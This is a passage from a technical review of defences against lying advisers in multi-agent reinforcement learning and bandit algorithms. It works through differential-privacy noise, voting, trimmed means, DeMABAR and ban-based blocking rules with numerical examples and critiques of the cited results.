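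Many systems use a looser definition of differential privacy, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality to allow the limit to fail for rare outputs. Ma and colleagues showed that a version of the theorem still holds, but only if the loss has a known maximum. For a student whose worst mistake could be very harmful, the strict definition is safer.

### Where the premises fail

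A long-standing teacher has more than one record. If it supplies 20 records and ε is 0.1 for each, faking all of them can multiply the student's loss by up to e², or about 7.4. To bring the factor back to 1.1, the student would have to lower ε to 0.005, which means adding 20 times as much noise.

Averaging can hide this problem. Suppose a teacher's score is the average of 20 reported rewards, each between 0 and 1. The sensitivity is then 0.05, and a student with a strict privacy budget (ε = 1) follows an honest teacher at 0.8 rather than one at 0.2 about 99.8% of the time. But that budget only covers a single false report, and a lying teacher reports all 20 of its own rewards, so it can move its average anywhere from 0 to 1. A faked score of 1.0 beats an honest 0.8 in 88% of choices, and the limit on the damage is e²⁰, the same as in the table's row for ε = 20. To protect itself against a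 lying teacher, the student has to count the teacher's whole history as one record. The sensitivity then returns to 1, and the student follows the honest teacher over the one at 0.2 only 57% of the time.

Ten liars working together, with one record each, can multiply the loss by up to e^(10ε), which is 22,026 when ε is 1. A single liar can do much the same by registering under several names, and noise makes this easier. In the example with nine bad teachers at 0.2 and one honest teacher at 0.8, the nine could all be the same agent. Noise would then raise the student's chance of following that agent from zero to 87%, even though the agent hasn't faked any scores.

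The sensitivity bound has to hold for liars as well. If scores are supposed to lie between 0 and 1 but nothing enforces this, a liar can claim a score of 20. A student with ε = 1 will then follow the liar over 99.99% of the time, because the noise is far too small to offset a lie that large. The guarantee holds only if the student treats any score above 1 as 1.

Differential privacy here limits the effect of a false score from an agent that the student could have chosen anyway. It doesn't limit the effect of a new agent joining, although the survey says it can ensure that "a malicious agent being in or out of" the system has little impact on the others. The student can't follow a liar that isn't there, so the probability of following it is zero before it joins. Afterwards it is 52% in the first example above, which is not a multiple of zero.

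This matters because a liar with a truthful score still gives false advice. In the two-teacher example with ε at 1, the student's expected loss is 2.13 if the liar's score is truthful and 2.62 if it is fake. The fake score multiplies the loss by 1.23, which is below the limit of 2.72. If the loss from following the liar were 5,000 instead of 5, the expected losses would be about 2,130 and 2,620. The student would lose a thousand times as much, but the ratio and the limit would be unchanged. Noise in the choice of teacher places no limit on the harm that a lie does after the student accepts it. A student that overwrites its Q-values would still need 14 tries to get rid of one false value of 20. Limiting that harm requires other defences, such as giving advice only a small weight in the student's own estimates.

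Hossain and colleagues object more generally that a strategic attacker can exploit the noise to make its false advice more effective.

The theorem still holds, but these objections considerably narrow its use. Adding noise suits a student that has many teachers, few of them liars, when the teachers' scores are easy to fake and the worst advice does limited harm. A student that can score teachers reliably from its own results would usually do better without this noise, keeping only the randomness it needs to explore.

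### One budget for noise and communication

Ye and colleagues also aimed to reduce the number of messages. In da Silva and colleagues' method, a student that wants advice broadcasts a request to every agent within reach. Ye and colleagues instead use the privacy budget to limit communication.

This works because privacy budgets add up. If a student uses the same records to choose a teacher m times, with a budget of ε each time, a change in one record can affect all m choices, so the limit on the whole series is e^(mε). A designer can therefore set a total budget in advance and deduct ε for each choice. According to Zhu and colleagues' survey, the system stops communicating when the total is used up.

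A single number then controls both the noise and the amount of advice, so more of one means less of the other. Suppose the total budget is 20 and the student chooses between an honest teacher with a score of 0.8 and a liar with a truthful score of 0.2:

| ε per request | Number of requests | Share that go to the honest teacher | Average lead of honest over lying answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 50.7% | 3.0 |
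| 1 | 20 | 57.4% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 81.8% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 99.8% | 1.0 |

However the student divides the budget, it can expect at most about three more honest answers than lies. If it spreads the budget over 200 requests, it gets a lot of advice, but nearly half is false.

A total of 20 is also far too large for a useful guarantee over the whole of learning. To keep the fake record's effect on the whole series below a factor of e, or 2.7, the total has to be 1. At 0.1 per request, an agent reaches that total after ten requests, but under da Silva and colleagues' rule an agent asks about 13 times in each state.

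If each choice uses different records, the total budget is the largest single ε rather than the sum. A student could arrange this by keeping separate scores for each state, so that its experience of a teacher in one state doesn't affect whom it asks in another. It would then have less evidence for each choice, and a liar with records in many states could still fake all of them.

Counting messages, as Torrey and Taylor did, would cap communication just as well without tying the cap to the noise. A privacy budget has the advantage of also measuring how much protection remains, but this measure is useful only where the guarantee's assumptions hold.

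### Differential advising

The same group also applied differential privacy to agents that are all honest. In *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ye and colleagues use it so that a teacher can advise on a state it has never visited, as long as it knows a similar one. Their aim is faster learning, which they contrast with the focus of earlier work on security.

In Ye and colleagues' example, a search-and-rescue robot sees whether each of the eight cells around it is empty or blocked, which gives 256 possible states. Under earlier methods, a teacher can help only if it has been in exactly the student's state. Ye and colleagues call two states neighbours if they differ in a single cell, by analogy with two datasets that differ in one record. Each state has eight neighbours, so a teacher that has visited one state can now advise in nine.

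A robot that wants advice (the student) first looks in its own table for a neighbouring state, which requires no communication. If it finds none, it asks the other robots. A robot may answer with its row of Q-values if it has visited the state or a neighbour of it at least as often as the student has. The student prefers advice from the most similar state. If the advice comes from the same state, the student uses it unchanged. Otherwise it adds Laplace noise to each Q-value and shifts its action probabilities towards the actions with above-average values.

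The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is how much Q-values can differ between neighbouring states. This is unknown until learning is over, so Ye and colleagues estimate it from the rewards. The reward is 10 for finding a victim and −5 for hitting an obstacle, so changing one cell can change a reward by 15. With a learning rate of 0.2, one update can change a Q-value by a fifth of that, so they take the sensitivity to be 3. When ε is 1, the noise added to each Q-value has an average size of 3.

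Here the privacy budget plays no part in limiting communication. Each robot has a separate allowance, C, which falls by 1 whenever it asks or answers. A robot that has been in a state n times and has C′ of its allowance left asks for advice with probability

P(ask) = √(C′/C) / √n

so after 25 visits, with half its allowance left, it asks 14% of the time. Below a minimum number of visits it doesn't ask at all, to avoid using up its allowance too early.

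The argument for adding the noise is weaker than the argument for sharing advice between similar states. Noise makes the answers from two neighbouring states hard to tell apart, but it doesn't make either answer more suitable for the other state. Suppose a teacher recommends moving right, and the student's state differs only in having an obstacle to the right. Random noise may change the recommendation, but it is just as likely to strengthen it. The advice's usefulness depends on a separate assumption, stated by Ye and colleagues, that a small change in the state doesn't change the rewards much.

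Ye and colleagues also present a theorem that differential advising gives an agent a higher average reward with a probability of at least 1 − β, for any β between 0 and 1. The proof doesn't support this, because it treats the gain as a weighted sum of Laplace noise, which is negative as often as it is positive. The theorem's formula allows a positive gain only when β is above one half, so it can't guarantee an improvement with a probability of more than 50%. The calculation also compares Q-values with noise to the same Q-values without it, so it doesn't show whether advice from a similar state is better than no advice.

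Their experiments are more encouraging. They report that the method did better than existing ones in complex environments, and Cheng (2022), in *Differential Privacy in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis by one of the paper's authors, describes large gains in learning with much less communication. Both gains could come from robots reusing advice in similar states and consulting their own tables first. A fair test of the noise would compare the method with a version that does both but adds no noise to the Q-values.

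This kind of noise wouldn't protect a student against liars either, because it is centred on the values the teacher sends, so false values remain false on average. Suppose a liar reports a value of 20 for a worthless action and the true value of 5 for the good action. If the student adds noise with an average size of 3 to both, the worthless action still looks better about 99% of the time.

The group has also used differential privacy in other ways. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning via knowledge transfer with differentially private noise* combines noise with relevance weights to make agents more robust to knowledge that would hinder them. Shen, Zhu and colleagues, in *A novel differentially private advising framework in cloud server environment*, let agents advise each other when their action sets differ by one action. In their example, university staff and students run the same assignment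 on cloud servers, but only the staff can use a private server. Older methods would rule out advice between the two groups. Shen and colleagues treat the extra server as one extra record, so the staff's experience with the public servers can still help the students.

Their rule for choosing a teacher would be dangerous if any of the agents were malicious. The student measures the distance between its own Q-values and those of each available neighbour:

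d² = Σₐ [Q_teacher(s, a) − Q_student(s, a)]²

If any distance exceeds a threshold, the student takes the neighbour with the largest distance as its teacher. This may be reasonable among honest agents, because an experienced agent's values tend to differ from a beginner's. But a liar can make its values as extreme as it likes, and the more they differ from the student's, the more likely the student is to choose it.

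## Combining advice from several teachers

Noise makes a student less likely to choose a lying teacher, but a student that does choose one still accepts its false advice in full. The student could instead ask several teachers and combine their answers, so that no single teacher decides what it does. The simplest methods require no records and no judgements about individual teachers.

Suppose a student and four honest teachers correctly value an action at 2, but a liar says it is worth 10. A second action is worth 3, and everyone, including the liar, agrees. The student chooses the better action as long as its estimate for the first action stays below 3.

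In a majority vote, each teacher names the action it rates highest, and the second action wins by four to one. A plain average of the five teachers' values for the first action is 3.6, so the student chooses wrongly. A weighted average that keeps 85% of the student's own estimate and adds 15% of the teachers' average gives

0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 3.6 = 2.24

A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, which gives exactly 2. The next table adds a bigger lie and a case where a second liar replaces an honest teacher.

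| | One liar says 10 | One liar says 100 | Two liars say 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Right, 4 to 1 | Right, 4 to 1 | Right, 3 to 2 |
| Plain average | 3.60 | 21.60 | 5.20 |
| Weighted average | 2.24 | 4.94 | 2.48 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.67 |

The weighted average shrinks every lie in the same proportion, so a big enough lie can still mislead the student. Here a single liar would have to report a little over 35. How well the trimmed mean works depends on the number of liars, not the size of their lies. Discarding one report at each end removes only one of the two tens, but discarding two at each end leaves only the middle report, which is 2.

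### Majority vote

Voting suits action advice because it needs no numbers and a liar can't exaggerate a vote. Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, use voting to build a "grand teacher". The first time a student reaches a state, it asks all its teachers for an action and stores the most common answer. Each teacher therefore needs a budget of only one piece of advice per state.

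The student then relies on the grand teacher less and less, so it can end up better than its teachers. In each round of learning, the student mixes the grand teacher's policy with one it has computed from its own experience. In the experiments, the grand teacher's weight started at a half and halved every round, so after ten rounds it was about 0.001.

Zhan and colleagues give an upper bound on the student's regret, which is the bound for learning alone multiplied by

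1 − β + ρβ

Here ρ is the grand teacher's regret divided by that of a student learning alone, and β is the weight on the grand teacher. A perfect teacher has a ρ of 0 and lowers the bound, while a teacher with a ρ above 1 raises it, so the student would do better to ignore that teacher. The formula indicates the direction of the effect better than its size, because it takes β from the round in which the grand teacher has the least weight. With a β of 0.001, even a perfect teacher would lower the bound by only 0.1%.

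The experiments tested the method on a combination lock, a grid with four rooms and a puzzle game with movable blocks, each with ten teachers. When all ten were optimal, the student matched the best possible policy from the start. When all ten gave random advice or recommended the worst action, the student did worse than one that got no advice, but still learned to act optimally eventually. These results are good evidence for letting the teachers' influence fade, but they provide little evidence about voting, because no panel mixed good teachers with bad ones.

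An honest majority is not enough for voting to work, because the honest teachers must also be reliable enough to outvote both the liars and any honest teachers who are mistaken. Suppose there are two possible actions and five honest teachers, each of whom independently picks the right one 70% of the time. Their majority is right 84% of the time. If a liar that always votes for the wrong action replaces one of them, the majority is right 65% of the time, which is worse than asking a single honest teacher. With two liars it is right only 34% of the time, because all three honest teachers must be right. A student that picked one of these five teachers at random would do better, at 42%.

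Liars can win a majority vote more easily when honest agents abstain. Da Silva and colleagues' AdhocTD takes a majority vote when a student receives several answers. Honest agents answer only some of the time, while a liar can always answer. Suppose a student can ask five honest agents and four liars. If each honest agent independently answers half of the requests and the liars all name the same action, the liars outnumber the honest answers 81% of the time.

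Voting also doesn't account for how much is at stake. The action "left" wins if three teachers slightly prefer it, even if two others know that it leads off a cliff.

### How repeated lies get through an average

As with a single lying teacher, repetition wears down the protection that a small weight gives. If the student stores the weighted average of 2.24 in its table and keeps getting the same advice, its estimate after n rounds is

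3.6 − 1.6 × 0.85ⁿ

This climbs towards 3.6, the teachers' average, and passes 3 on the seventh round. From then on the student picks the wrong action.

Each time the student picks the worse action, the reward moves its estimate a tenth of the way back to 2, because the learning rate is 0.1, but the next round of advice pushes the estimate up again. The two effects balance when the estimate is about 3.02 at the moment of choosing, which is just far enough above 3 to keep the student choosing wrongly for as long as the advice continues. A student that asked less often, or learned faster from its own rewards, would recover.

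The drift is much worse if the honest teachers are also students. Suppose all five honest agents ask one another and the liar for advice, and nobody tries the action. Their estimates then rise together towards the liar's 10, instead of towards 3.6, and pass 6 after 23 rounds. If they all try the action after every round of advice, their estimates still level off at around 3.7.

The student can avoid this by keeping its own evidence separate from the pooled estimate. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in bandit algorithms, where agents feed each pooled estimate into the next and the liars' influence accumulates. In the paper's method, each agent shares only the average of the rewards it has received itself, and recalculates the pooled estimate from scratch each time. The student in the example could do something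 similar by keeping a second table for its own experience. Its pooled estimate would then stay at 2.24 however often the liar repeated the lie.

### BRNES

The 85% weight comes from Hossain and colleagues' BRNES, which has two defences against false advice.

One defence is a changing neighbourhood, where a student asks only the agents inside a square zone around it. The zone is larger when the grid is big or has few agents in it. Because the zone moves with the student and all the agents start each episode in random places, the same liar is unlikely to be near the same student for long. This spreads the lies among the students but doesn't reduce their number. If 40% of the agents are liars, then on average about 40% of a student's neighbours are too.

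The other defence is the weighted average, which the student works out for each action and stores in its table before choosing what to do.

Hossain and colleagues tested BRNES on three grids, in which 5, 10 or 20 agents had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles that moved at every step. The attackers sent shuffled and noisy Q-values. The researchers compared BRNES with AdhocTD, which has no defence designed for false advice, and differential advising, which was designed for honest agents. The table gives the average learning time, in seconds, before the agents reached the goal.

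| Grid | Attackers | AdhocTD | Differential advising | BRNES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0% | 91 | 700 | 552 |
| 5 × 5 | 20% | 3,125 | 777 | 585 |
| 5 × 5 | 40% | 4,170 | 970 | 754 |
| 10 × 10 | 0% | 750 | 1,033 | 1,189 |
| 10 × 10 | 30% | 14,846 | 2,470 | 1,598 |
| 10 × 10 | 40% | 15,640 | 2,660 | 1,878 |
| 30 × 30 | 0% | 45,488 | 71,479 | 61,694 |
| 30 × 30 | 30% | 164,853 | 95,173 | 73,741 |
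| 30 × 30 | 40% | 245,426 | 146,296 | 103,787 |

In the medium grid, 40% attackers increased AdhocTD's time from 750 seconds to 15,640, about 21 times as long, and BRNES's from 1,189 to 1,878, an increase of 58%. The agents' Q-values also settled sooner under BRNES. With 30% attackers in the same grid, they settled in fewer than 200 episodes, compared with about 400 under differential advising and about 900 under AdhocTD.

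Without attackers, AdhocTD was the fastest method in every grid, ahead of BRNES. BRNES's advantage over differential advising isn't always due to its defences. In the small grid, BRNES took 21% less time than differential advising without attackers and 22% less with 40% attackers, so the attack hardly changed the gap. The defences seem to matter more in the larger grids. In the medium grid, BRNES was 15% slower than differential advising without attackers and 29% faster with 40% attackers.

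Differential advising is therefore a weak baseline for this test. Ye and colleagues' 2020 defence, which adds noise to the choice of teacher, would have been a more informative comparison, but Hossain and colleagues didn't test it.

The BRNES experiments also didn't include a student that gets no advice, and such a student might have done as well. BRNES may owe much of its robustness to how little its students take from any teacher. Part of the reason is that BRNES also protects the teachers' privacy, because a student that kept asking for advice could otherwise work out where a teacher had been. Before an honest teacher sends its four Q-values for a state, it randomly replaces some of them with others from the same row. At the setting used in the experiments (ε = 1), each value is sent unchanged only 30% of the time, compared with 25% by pure chance. On average, about 7% of the difference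 between two actions' values remains, and the student then gives the advice a weight of 15%, so one round of honest advice passes on about 1% of that difference. A liar has no reason to add this noise.

The rule for when to ask for advice is also puzzling. Hossain and colleagues intend students to ask in states they know poorly, but in the published algorithm a student asks when a number that falls as a state becomes more familiar is below 0.1. With the listed settings, a student asks on nearly every visit to a state from about the hundredth onwards, as long as its budget lasts. This may be a misprint. If the experiments worked this way, the students had plenty of their own evidence before they received any false advice, which would have made that advice less harmful.

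### Discarding the extremes

A weighted average limits the effect of a lie by discounting all advice, including true advice. Trimming can do better because it compares the teachers' reports with one another. The student assumes that at most f of its teachers are lying and, for each action, discards the f highest and f lowest reports.

Some lies remain after trimming, but they are harmless because each falls between two honest reports. The student must have discarded f reports above such a lie, and at most f − 1 of those can come from the other liars, so at least one is honest. The same is true of the reports discarded below it.

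Suppose the four honest teachers in the example give estimates of 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2, which average 2. If the liar says 10, the student discards 10 and 1.8, and the remaining three estimates average 2.07. The result is the same if the liar says 1,000. A subtle lie does no better, since the student would keep a report of 2.15 but the average would be only 2.05.

The liar's influence thus depends on how much the honest teachers disagree. If their estimates were 0, 1, 3 and 4, the same lie would move the average from 2 to 2.67. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for reinforcement learning. Its agents all observe the same events but receive different rewards, and they estimate the long-run value of a fixed policy for the whole group. Each agent represents its estimate as a list of numbers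 and trims its neighbours' lists one position at a time. Byzantine agents can prevent the group from learning accurate values when it uses a plain average, but with trimming the honest agents end up agreeing with one another and close to the right answer.

The lasting error in the honest agents' estimates depends on how much their rewards differ and how many neighbours they have. If they all receive the same reward, the Byzantine agents cause no lasting error, though some remains from summarising many states in a short list of numbers. The guarantee holds only if the number of reports each agent trims at each end is at least the number of its Byzantine neighbours and less than a third of the number of its honest ones. It covers agents that evaluate a policy, but not agents that use the estimates to change their behaviour.

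Trimming can also work on individual rewards instead of teachers' averages. In Dubey and Pentland (2020), *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making*, agents facing the same bandit problem pass on every reward they receive, and a Byzantine agent replaces some of them with random draws from a fixed distribution. This is a much weaker opponent than the usual Byzantine agent, because it doesn't adapt or plan. Even so, the error doesn't shrink to zero as the data grow. It includes a term of

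σ√ε

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and ε is the share of false reports. If σ is 0.5 and 1% of the reports are false, this is 0.05. The guarantee then breaks down for arms whose averages differ by 0.1 or less, however much data the agents collect. In Dubey and Pentland's simulation, 200 cooperating agents had much less regret than agents working alone, but only one report in a thousand was false.

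They also noticed a conflict that applies to BRNES. They keep an agent's rewards private by sharing only averages with added noise, but their trimming needs the individual rewards. They leave open whether one system can do both.

Zhu and colleagues' method is designed to withstand fully Byzantine agents. For each arm, an agent sends its neighbours the average reward it has received and the number of times it has pulled the arm. A student ignores neighbours that have pulled the arm much less often than it has. If more than 2f neighbours remain, it removes the f highest and f lowest of their averages and averages the rest with its own. Otherwise, it uses only its own average.

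Because of this fallback, the upper bound on each honest agent's regret is never higher than the standard bound for an agent using UCB1 alone. If every agent has at least 3f + 1 neighbours, the bound for the group as a whole is strictly lower.

In the simulations, a liar overstated the second-best of four arms and understated the best. Four honest agents using the method still did better than agents learning alone. But when the network kept changing at random, some versions did worse than learning alone. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a gap between theory and practice.

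### DeMABAR

The improvement that Zhu and colleagues prove is only a constant factor, whereas honest agents that divide the exploration can cut their regret roughly in proportion to their number. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, which appeared at the 2026 AAAI conference, shows that trimming can preserve most of this benefit. Its algorithm, DeMABAR, works in rounds of increasing length:

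1. Each agent estimates how far each arm is behind the best one, and plans its pulls accordingly. The number of pulls is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the estimated gap, up to a cap. An arm that seems 0.1 worse than the best gets about 25 times as many pulls as one that seems 0.5 worse, because a small gap is harder to measure.
2. At the end of the round, the agents send their neighbours the total reward from each arm and the number of pulls.
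3. Each agent sets aside reports based on too few pulls, trims the highest and lowest of the others, and averages what is left to get its estimates for the next round.

No arm ever drops out completely, so a lie that makes a good arm look bad can't remove it permanently. The agents also communicate rarely, with at most 13 rounds for ten agents making 50,000 pulls each, whereas Zhu and colleagues' agents send a message after every pull.

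The same argument about lies that survive trimming applies here, as long as fewer than half of each honest agent's neighbours are Byzantine. If the Byzantine share is at most α, discarding a share α of the reports from each end leaves a share 1 − 2α, which would be zero if α were one half.

The leading part of the bound on an honest agent's regret is, up to a constant,

1/(1 − 2α) · Σₖ (ln VT)² / (v · Δₖ)

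where V is the number of agents, T is the number of pulls, Δₖ is the gap for arm k, and v is roughly the number of agents in the neighbourhood. The v in the denominator is the benefit of working together. The factor 1/(1 − 2α) is the price of distrust, and it comes directly from the trimming. In a neighbourhood of 20 with α at 0.25, only ten reports count towards each estimate, so every agent has to do a tenth of the exploring instead of a twentieth.

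| α | Share of reports left | 1/(1 − 2α) | What 20 agents are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 80% | 1.25 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 2 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 20% | 5 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 10% | 10 | 2 |

This loss occurs whether or not any agent lies, because the designer has to choose α in advance. If a cautious designer sets it to 0.45, the agents lose 90% of the benefit of having neighbours. Some loss is unavoidable, however, because according to the paper, an earlier result by Zhu and colleagues implies that no algorithm can avoid the factor 1/(1 − 2α).

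DeMABAR's bound also contains the square of a logarithm, while the bound for learning alone contains only the logarithm. With ten agents and 50,000 pulls, and ignoring constants, an agent would need about 16 reports left after trimming before DeMABAR's bound became the lower of the two. This figure is rough, because the constants could raise or lower it a lot.

In experiments on a small network with two Byzantine agents, where no honest agent had more than one of them as a neighbour, DeMABAR did better than Zhu and colleagues' method and one of the two algorithms without communication. The other, IND-FTRL, did about as well as DeMABAR. The paper explains that Byzantine agents can't affect an agent that doesn't communicate, and that the network may have been too small to show the benefits of cooperation. It predicts that DeMABAR would have a clear advantage in larger networks but doesn't test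 this. The simulated rewards also had a standard deviation of only 0.01, so each agent learned unusually much from its own pulls and had less need of advice.

DeMABAR therefore makes a strong case that a group can keep learning together despite liars, but a weaker one that any particular student should bother to ask. Its guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The agents know an upper bound on the share of liars.
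- That bound holds in every honest agent's neighbourhood, and not just on average.
- All the agents face the same bandit problem.
- Honest agents keep to the same schedule and use only first-hand reports, because a liar could alter a message that it passed on.

The condition on neighbourhoods can fail for some students even when most of the population is honest. Suppose 30% of a large population are liars and each student has five neighbours chosen at random. About 16% of students then have at least three liars among their neighbours, and trimming can't help them. With 10% liars, this happens to fewer than 1% of students.

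A designer who guesses α too low gets no guarantee against Byzantine agents. But the paper also covers a milder attack, in which the attacker has a limited budget for altering the rewards agents receive. If this attack reaches more agents than α allows for, the extra regret is at most proportional to that budget.

### When honest teachers disagree or are outnumbered

Votes and trimmed means rely on honest teachers roughly agreeing and outnumbering the liars. This assumption is reasonable when similar agents have all practised the same task for a long time, but less so early in learning, when students need the most help.

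In the first example, the five teachers reported 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10. The teacher that reported 10 might be lying, or it might be the only one that has ever found the treasure at the end of the corridor, in which case the other four are wrong. As with an evenly divided panel, the reports alone aren't enough to tell which. If the teacher is right, trimming discards its report and voting ignores it. In Subramanian and colleagues' Pommerman experiment, where each of the four teachers knew a different skill, usually no other teacher agreed with the one worth listening to.

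It would help if teachers gave no advice about states they don't know. Ye and colleagues point out that an agent can produce Q-values even for a state it has never visited, but these are just the arbitrary numbers it started with. Differential advising therefore bars teachers that know a state less well than the student. If the other four teachers gave no advice for this reason, the student would receive only the expert's 10, but a liar that exaggerated its experience could also leave the student with only its own 10. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, a single report is too few to trim, so the student would fall back on its own estimate and still miss the treasure.

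The student could also try the action. If the outlier's claim is false, the student loses 1 on that try, the difference between 3 and 2. If the claim is true, the student gains 7. A single try is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a one in eight chance that the outlier is right, and the threshold is even lower if the student will return to this state many times. The test is too risky in a task where one wrong move can wreck the robot.

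Copied errors cause the opposite problem, which is that the teachers agree too much. The 84% accuracy of a vote among five honest teachers assumes that they make mistakes independently. If they all learned from the same source and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the student learns no more from five teachers than from one. Zhan and colleagues' ten worst teachers are an extreme case, since they agreed completely.

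Copying also lets one liar corrupt more reports than trimming can remove. Suppose the student trims one report at each end, and two honest teachers have already accepted the liar's value of 10. The reports are now 2, 2, 10, 10 and 10, and the trimmed mean is 7.33. The student is right to assume there is only one liar, but honest teachers are repeating the lie. DeMABAR and the method of Zhu and colleagues prevent this by having agents report only rewards they have received themselves. Q-values are harder to protect, because an agent computes each one partly from its estimates for later states, which may contain other agents' advice.

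Finally, registering under several names works against these methods, as it does against noise, because the methods treat each name as a separate teacher. In the first example, the liar needs five names to outvote four honest teachers, but only two to defeat a trimmed mean that discards one report at each end. With two names, the reports would be 2, 2, 2, 2, 10 and 10, and the student's estimate would rise to 4, enough to make it choose the wrong action. Setting α higher doesn't solve this, because a liar that can invent as many names as it likes can exceed any share below one half. Whoever runs the system has to make identities hard to fake, for example by registering each robot or requiring it to be physically present.

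## Blocking teachers whose advice fails

Noise and trimming apply the same rule to every teacher, even one whose last ten recommendations all failed. A student could instead stop asking a teacher whose advice fails. But honest teachers also give bad advice, especially early in learning, and a student that blocks them too quickly loses help it may need later.

Vial and colleagues designed a blocking rule for their bandit problem. In that problem, a single liar eventually cancels the benefit of working together if honest agents believe everything they hear.

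### How the rule works

As before, each honest agent keeps a few arms permanently and two more temporarily. Time is divided into phases that get longer. In the simulations, phase j ends after round j², so phase 3 lasts 5 rounds and phase 100 lasts 199. Within a phase, a student chooses among the arms it holds with a version of UCB1, so arms with high rewards tend to get the most pulls. At the end of phase j, the student checks whether the arm a teacher recommended at the end of the previous phase got the most pulls. If a different arm did, the student blocks that teacher until phase j². It then asks a random teacher that it isn't blocking for a new recommendation and swaps arms in the usual way.

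Phase j² ends at round j⁴, so a ban that starts at round t lasts until round t². The ban's length depends only on when the advice failed, because the student keeps no count of earlier failures. Vial and colleagues compare their growing bans to the policies of websites such as Stack Exchange, which suggests suspensions of 7, 30 and 365 days for successive offences.

### Why bans start short and grow

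Suppose a student catches a liar in phase 10 and blocks it until phase 100. If the liar lies again as soon as it can, the next ban runs to about phase 10,000 and the one after that to about phase 100 million. By phase 10,000 the liar has misled this student twice. If every ban lasted 90 phases, the liar could have misled the student about 110 times by then, and the number would keep growing in proportion to time. The liar could then recommend every bad arm repeatedly, as it can when nobody blocks it.

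Permanent bans would stop the liar sooner, but they would also punish honest mistakes. An honest teacher may not know any good arms yet, may misjudge which of its arms is best, or may recommend a good arm that happens to give low rewards when the student tries it. With 100 arms and 20 honest agents, for example, a student holds about seven arms at a time but phase 3 has only five rounds, so even the best arm can easily fail to get the most pulls. Students who permanently banned teachers for this could block everyone who knows the best arm, and would then lose reward in every later round. Under the growing schedule, a ban from phase 3 ends after phase 9, at round 81.

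Once every honest agent has found the best arm and can reliably recognise it, honest teachers recommend only that arm and their students no longer block them, so the long bans fall mainly on liars.

### What the bound promises

For m malicious agents, n honest agents and K arms, Vial and colleagues prove that each honest agent's regret grows at most in proportion to

(m + K/n) · ln T / Δ

if every worse arm trails the best by the same gap Δ. The K/n is the agent's own share of the exploring. The m is there because each liar can make the agent explore only a limited number of bad arms in the long run. With 100 arms, 20 honest agents and 5 liars, the multiplier is 10, compared with 100 for an agent learning alone. With 95 liars it is also 100, so nothing is gained.

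The proof splits time at round T^(1/K), after the best arm has spread. Before that round, liars may make the agent explore every arm. The reward lost by exploring one arm grows with the logarithm of time, and ln T^(1/K) is only (ln T)/K, so exploring all K arms in this period loses about as much reward as exploring one arm over the full T rounds. After that round, a liar can introduce bad arms at roughly T^(1/K), T^(2/K), T^(4/K) and so on, which is about seven times if K is 100. A more careful argument shows that the total reward lost per liar doesn't grow with K.

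The simple multiplier leaves out constants that matter in practice. With bans until phase j², the full bound replaces m + K/n with

3(m + 2) + K/n + 1

and the figure for learning alone becomes K − 1. In the example, 5 liars give a multiplier of 27 against 99, and the guaranteed benefit disappears at 29 liars instead of 95. Longer bans would lower the factor of 3, though never below 2, and would delay the spread of the best arm. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the method needs a larger exploration bonus than UCB1, which raises the bound for each arm. At the setting used in the simulations, the bound per arm is twice UCB1's, so compared with a student running plain UCB1 alone, the guaranteed benefit ends at 13 liars.

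The bound also includes a fixed amount for the time before the best arm has spread. This amount doesn't grow with T, but with five permanent arms per agent and a gap of 0.1, one term in it is of the order of 500⁸, or about 4 × 10²¹. The theorem therefore describes the very long run and is of little use for predicting how a group would do over 100,000 rounds.

In simulations with 25 honest agents, 10 liars and 100 arms, agents that blocked teachers whose advice failed had less than half the regret of agents that trusted everyone. Their regret was closer to that of agents that knew the liars from the start than to that of agents that never communicated.

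The guarantee also requires at least one honest agent to hold the best arm permanently. If 20 agents each pick five of 100 arms at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them picks the best one. Giving each agent 15 arms cuts this to 4%, but each agent then has to explore more arms.

### When not everyone can talk to everyone

The original proof assumes that any agent can ask any other, so the agent that holds the best arm can recommend it directly to each of the others. In most networks, the recommendation has to pass from neighbour to neighbour. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) shows that the original blocking rule can then fail badly, because honest agents block one another and the recommendation stops spreading.

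Their example places the honest agents in a line, with one liar connected to all of them. Suppose there are ten honest agents and ten arms. The best arm always gives a reward of 1, four mediocre arms give between 0.87 and 0.93, and five give nothing. Agents 6 to 10 start out knowing only the worthless arms, so they depend on the other half of the line to learn about better ones.

For 255 phases the liar recommends only arms that the agents already hold and are about to pull most, so nobody blocks it. In phase 256 it tells agent 7 about an arm with a reward of 0.87. In the next phase agent 7 asks agent 6, which still knows only worthless arms and honestly recommends one. That arm is much worse than the one from the liar, so agent 7 blocks agent 6 until phase 66,564, which ends at about round 4.4 billion. Until then the best arm can't spread beyond agent 6. When the ban ends, the liar gives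 agent 8 a slightly better arm, so agent 7's next recommendation looks poor and agent 8 blocks agent 7 until about phase 4.4 billion.

The attack works only if the agents happen to contact one another in the right order, which becomes less likely as the line gets longer. But the delays grow much faster than this probability shrinks, so the average regret of the last agent is still at least of the order of e^(e^(n/3)) once enough time has passed. Without blocking, information takes about n steps to travel along a line.

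The harm in this attack came from the blocking rule, which compares a recommended arm with the student's other arms. A liar can therefore discredit an honest teacher by recommending a better arm to the same student. None of the liar's advice directly made its student worse off, and agent 7 went from earning nothing to 0.87 per round.

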